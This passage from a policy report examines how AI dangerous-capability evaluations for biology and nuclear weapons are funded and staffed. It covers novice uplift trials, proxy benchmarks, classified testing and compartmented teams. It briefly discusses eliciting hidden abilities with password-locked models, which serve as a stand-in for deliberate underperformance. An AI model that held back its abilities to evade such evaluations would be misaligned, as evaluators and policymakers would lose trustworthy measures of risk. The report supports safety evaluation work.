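A pooled fund weakens the link between funding and results, because no single company can withdraw a grant. The AI Safety Fund had a further safeguard at first because an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it. Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the industry's own Forum took over. The Forum says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks. This may be sensible, but it gives the Forum more influence over what counts as urgent.

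Funders can be closely involved in the research they pay for, as they were in the Active Site trial. The Forum was one of the trial's three funders, and three of the Forum's four founding members made the models it tested. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or carried out, and nothing suggests that anyone interfered. The team registered its main measure before participants started work, so nobody could later replace it with one that gave a more favourable result. But a result that reassures the companies' customers would be easier to accept if the companies' association had not been represented on the board that authorised its publication.

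Philanthropy is less independent of the AI companies than it looks, because some donors have invested in them. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The other investors in that round included Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences also gave to the fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. These donors may care more about safety than about their investments, and they fund work that can embarrass Anthropic, but grant announcements should still mention such holdings.

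Government funding may come with pressure not to publish. In June 2026 a US senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are right, taxpayers were funding tests whose results only officials and developers could see. Such an order would withhold harmless scores along with hazardous details.

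Governments also accept help from the companies they test. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is putting in. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but ministers who rely on that help may hesitate to criticise either company. AISI's research fund, the Alignment Project, which has grown to more than £27 million, also takes company money. Business Today (2026) reports that an outside organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's contribution, which puts some distance between the donor and the researchers.

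A levy would avoid several of these problems. American banks and nuclear plants already pay fees that support their inspectors, and a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. Split equally among the six companies in the White House accord, IFP's $84 million budget would cost each of them $14 million a year. A levy would require legislation, and it wouldn't remove industry influence. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, renegotiates its fees and review targets with drug companies every five years.

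A levy spent by a public body looks like the best way to fund routine tests before a release, as long as the law also requires the body to publish what it safely can. Philanthropy suits riskier early work, which officials may find hard to justify and companies may not want done.

### The case against funding it

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would rather not fund this research, partly because it can advance the abilities it measures. Better methods of drawing out a hidden skill help anyone who wants that skill, and a good test gives developers a target to train towards. For example, the AI Safety Fund gave a grant for benchmarks on AI-driven experimental design to FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for science. A developer could use such benchmarks to make its models safer or just to make them better scientists.

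Funders can reduce this risk by keeping tests private, as with the European tender, which pays for evaluation tools that only the Commission will hold. They can also favour studies of what people do with existing models, such as Active Site's, over studies that train new models. The objection is stronger against elicitation research, which a funder should support only if others are likely to find the method soon anyway.

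Testers may also create hazardous material, such as step-by-step instructions or records of successful answers. Active Site limited this risk by using a stand-in virus that can't reproduce by itself. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work and that safety officers watched the participants. American researchers who take federal money must also comply with the 2026 ban on certain biology experiments.

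But a safe substitute is informative only if it resembles the real danger, and that resemblance makes it hazardous too. METR wants future trials to test whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs. A harmless version of such a trial would be much harder to devise than one for beginners, and METR accepts that the work needs stricter oversight. A funder could reasonably pay for the beginners' trial and refuse to fund the experts' trial until somebody has shown how to run it safely.

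False reassurance is the objection that best fits the existing evidence. A hurried reader could take the Active Site result to mean that AI doesn't help people make viruses, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested beginners, who are not the people most likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models were out of date by the time the results came out in February 2026.

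Hong and colleagues say most of this themselves, and having no trial would have been worse. Policymakers would have relied on question sets, which had suggested that models outperformed most virologists, and on forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The trial also established how often beginners succeed without AI. Nobody had known this rate, and later trials can use it.

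Funders could prevent much of the misreading with a few conditions. They could refuse to pay for trials too small to detect an effect that would matter, and require researchers to register the main measure in advance and publish the result, whatever it is. Summaries should name the models and the date in their first lines. Governments can apply the same standard to their own testers. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK's procurement site, records an outside review of AISI's risk assessment methods for about £64,000, a very small fraction of the institute's budget.

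The money might also do more good if it went to safeguards. METR argues that developers should build these before a trial shows an urgent need, because filters for dangerous questions can take months to develop, and waiting for proof of danger would leave a gap in protection. That is a good argument against using tests as a reason to delay, but developers also need to know when a filter must work reliably and whether it blocks too much legitimate science. METR gives a 15-percentage-point increase in beginners' success as an example of a result that would bear on policy. Before the trial starts, a funder could ask the developer or government concerned what it would do if the increase were that large.

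## Training experts without spreading hazardous details

Few qualified testers are available to hire, so governments and companies will have to train many of the people they need. If they teach recruits all the hazardous material, any recruit might leak or misuse it. How much of this material a tester needs to learn depends partly on how much of the skill can be written down.

### Written and tacit knowledge

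Sociologists of technology Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps cannot be, according to Physics Today. A cello score is explicit, but knowing how hard to press the bow is mostly tacit. Secrecy rules mainly protect documents, so they work best when an attacker lacks documents rather than tacit knowledge.

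The Nth Country Experiment tested how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon without secret documents. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to produce a credible bomb design using only public information. A third also took part, according to Wellerstein's *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012). They could use computers and ask laboratory staff to run experiments, but the staff also had to rely on published techniques. After three person-years they had designed a plutonium weapon that, if it worked, would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003). Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that Livermore concluded a government with limited resources could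 develop a credible weapon.

By the mid-1960s, secrecy about the basic design was at best a weak barrier to capable physicists. The experiment is much weaker evidence about other kinds of secrecy, because the organisers had excluded engineering and manufacturing problems and nobody built the bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a country needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Even the design is open to doubt, because two reviewers with better computer codes disagreed with some of the team's figures, although the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redactions make their criticism hard to interpret.

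MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to examine the skills a paper design leaves out. In The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller against joining the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the design work would offer little challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them again would have to redevelop much of the skill, even with the old documents.

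On this view, a leaked document helps an attacker less than it seems to, and defenders cannot preserve their expertise just by guarding documents. If a government kept all newcomers away from practical work, it would eventually have nobody who could judge a model's laboratory advice.

The barrier may be lower in biology. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a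 false sense of security.

### Trials with novices

An AI model might lower the barrier further by answering a beginner's questions the way an experienced colleague would. Several groups have tested this by giving some novices access to AI models and others only the internet.

In Active Site's trial, the largest in a laboratory, AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. In a small pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked novices to make bacteria produce a harmless protein (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues gave novices tasks done entirely on computers (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Their study had 57 novices, according to a comparison of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language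 Models* (2026).

| Trial | Novices | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Make bacteria produce a protein, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |

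The Los Alamos result could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear about one time in four even if AI made no difference. Active Site's cell-growing result just missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models helped more with work on a screen. Britain's AISI found something similar when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one.

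One explanation is that text can't teach manual skill. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chats and found another reason. One task was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and join them. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested a 21% success rate for the hands-on work. Many of the 56, however, had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the possible success rate to 41%.

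Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger benefit.

More recent evidence is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, described a small trial that compared how well two models, Beam and Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The results were not statistically significant, and the participants did no laboratory work. Reflection has only begun laboratory trials. Trials with complete beginners may also miss the people AI helps most. Chan and colleagues think users with some university biology can ask better questions and judge the answers.

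### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in task calls for some of the same skills as a dangerous one but uses safe materials. With Active Site's harmless virus, participants could practise growing cells and making virus particles, and the researchers could learn how to run such a trial. For the AI half of the job, an engineer can learn to draw out a model's hidden abilities by practising on password-locked models in which the only hidden ability is answering ordinary multiple-choice questions.

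Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest five requirements for a good stand-in, in order of importance:

1. It must be safe even if participants make a likely mistake.
2. Few or no people should manage it without AI, or the trial can't show that AI helped.
3. It should resemble something a plausible attacker would have to do.
4. People who fail one stage should still be able to attempt the next.
5. Success should depend on a measurement, not an observer's opinion.

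Their own task was too easy, since most of the internet group's work succeeded. Active Site had the opposite problem, since few people in either group completed its core tasks. The second requirement can therefore be taken too far. Dividing a task into separate stages helps because researchers can still measure how far people got when hardly anyone finishes.

Stand-ins can also mislead by leaving out difficult parts of the real task. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that success would not show that somebody could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone. Results can also depend on the equipment. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers repeatedly received instructions from one version of ChatGPT to press a red button on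 machines that didn't have one.

### Proxy questions

Proxy questions test harmless or mildly sensitive knowledge that tends to go with hazardous knowledge. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its makers removed material they considered too sensitive to publish. A student anywhere could use it to learn how to test a model, or to check whether a method had made a model forget hazardous knowledge.

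A high score does not show that the model can help a person do anything. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) still uses the biology questions but says its results measure changes in benchmark scores, not human capability. A low score can also mislead, because a developer may have made the model forget the proxy facts but not the dangerous ones.

Newer tests are closer to practical work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory problems that its makers developed with 57 expert virologists. AISI asks models to write whole procedures, grades the procedures out of ten and has tried some of them in a real laboratory. It does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks. Marshall and colleagues, whose BioTIER questions test refusals, also describe ABLE, which tests how well language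 models use protein design software.

Even practical questions can be poor predictors of how much a model will help a novice. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was one of the models that gave Active Site's novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. Experts wrote those questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Proxy questions are still a cheap way to decide which models to test in a full trial. They are also good training material, as long as trainees learn that the scores prove little.

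### Cleared staff in secure facilities

Some tests can't avoid real secrets. Under American law, information about designing nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it is written, even if its author used only public sources. The Nth Country physicists therefore needed security clearances. A private company that asks its model for weapon designs has the same problem, and its staff may not know enough to judge the answers.

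The solution is to let people who already have clearance do the testing, in a place where they can discuss the results. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

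NNSA's testers could compare Claude's answers with what weapon designers know. But secure testing by itself trains only people who already have clearance. An engineer without clearance who learns only that a model failed can't tell what to fix.

### Dividing a project

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic found a way to work together while keeping their secret information separate. NNSA listed signs that distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

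To test the classifier, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, according to the company and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked the labels without needing to read users' conversations. Anthropic's staff learned to build a nuclear safeguard without needing the classified information behind the list or learning how to build a weapon.

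The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Those figures imply that only about 80 of the prompts were harmless. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. Reviewing flagged conversations together corrected those mistakes. The artificial prompts had protected both sides' secrets but were tidier than what people really type.

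Dividing a project can also hide errors that only someone with several pieces could notice. Rodriguez and colleagues found the problem in Active Site's DNA task by comparing requests for materials with notebooks and chats. If three people had each held one of those records, the figure of 56 might have gone uncorrected. Someone must see enough of the project to check it, and that person needs the most careful vetting.

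### Working alongside experts

AI researchers can also learn by working beside people who already have the hazardous knowledge. The Los Alamos pilot brought together theoretical biologists, biochemists and staff from the laboratory's national security AI office. A technician checked in advance that the task could be done with the materials provided, and observers watched the volunteers at work. This setup allowed the team to discover that the machine did not have the red button mentioned in the chats, which someone reading only the chats would have had no reason to suspect.

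A shorter collaboration can be enough when the AI team mainly needs to know what to ask. DualChem, a test of whether models recognise risky chemistry requests, came from an agreement between Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre. Government specialists helped choose its scope and question categories, as Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem*.

Placements are slow, since an expert can supervise only a few people, and visitors may learn more hazardous detail than the job requires. They may also pick up their hosts' mistakes. For example, subject experts were among the forecasters who greatly overestimated how many of Active Site's novices would finish the core tasks. Growing cells also turned out to be easier than people had expected, given that it depends on tacit skill. Visitors need to see experimental results as well as hear what experts believe.

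### An example team

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could help someone misuse biology. Two cleared biologists write 200 questions. Two engineers without clearance practise on a separate harmless set, then write the program that asks the model the real questions. The team uses its own copy of the model, because anyone with access to the logs on the developer's ordinary servers could read the questions.

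| Who | Questions | Model's answers | Scores | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | All | All | For each question | Full version |
| Engineers | Practice set | Practice set, plus length and error messages for the rest | Totals | No hazardous examples |
| Statistician | Code numbers | None | For each code number | No hazardous examples |
| Outside reviewer, cleared | All | A random 40 | For each question | Full version |
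| Developer's safeguards staff | Subjects covered | Only those needed to build a filter | By subject | No other hazardous examples |
| Public | A few harmless examples | None | Total, with the experts' score | Summary |

The model gets 90 of 200 questions right, or 45%, compared with an average of 50% for human experts. An engineer then notices that 30 answers stopped at exactly the same length. The program had cut them off, and the biologists had marked them wrong. The model scored 53% on the 170 complete answers, so the first score may have been falsely reassuring. The engineers raise the length limit, and the team repeats those 30 questions before drawing a conclusion. The engineer caught the mistake without reading any hazardous answers, because running the practice set had taught the engineers what a cut-off answer looks like.

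The outside reviewer then re-marks 40 randomly chosen answers. If the biologists had marked 20 of the 200 wrongly, the reviewer would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. With only four wrong marks, the chance would fall to about 60%. The reviewer also has to check whether the questions were good, since careful marking doesn't make up for a bad test.

Understanding a strange answer may require knowledge of both the biology and the software. The team can let a biologist and an engineer look at it together, and record who saw what. If this happens every day, the division of work is wrong, and at least one engineer should get clearance.

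### The cost of closed work

Clearances shrink the pool of possible testers. American nuclear clearances normally require citizenship, while AI companies recruit worldwide. Reported plans for clearances in cryptography would raise the same problem. The example team limits the loss by requiring clearance for only three people. Foreign researchers could still run tests for years without ever qualifying to lead one, though, and some of the best people would probably choose other work.

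Closed groups also produce findings that outsiders can't reconcile with published ones. AISI says novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. AISI may have used better models, easier tasks or more persistent volunteers. It gave few details of those studies but said it hoped to publish more.

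Active Site's trial, by contrast, became more useful after publication because another group could examine its records and correct part of the explanation. When notebooks and chats are too sensitive to publish, researchers can often let vetted outsiders check them instead.

Closed work can also stay closed for decades. The government released part of the Nth Country report only in 1995, 28 years after Livermore completed it, and the reviewers' criticism was still heavily redacted.
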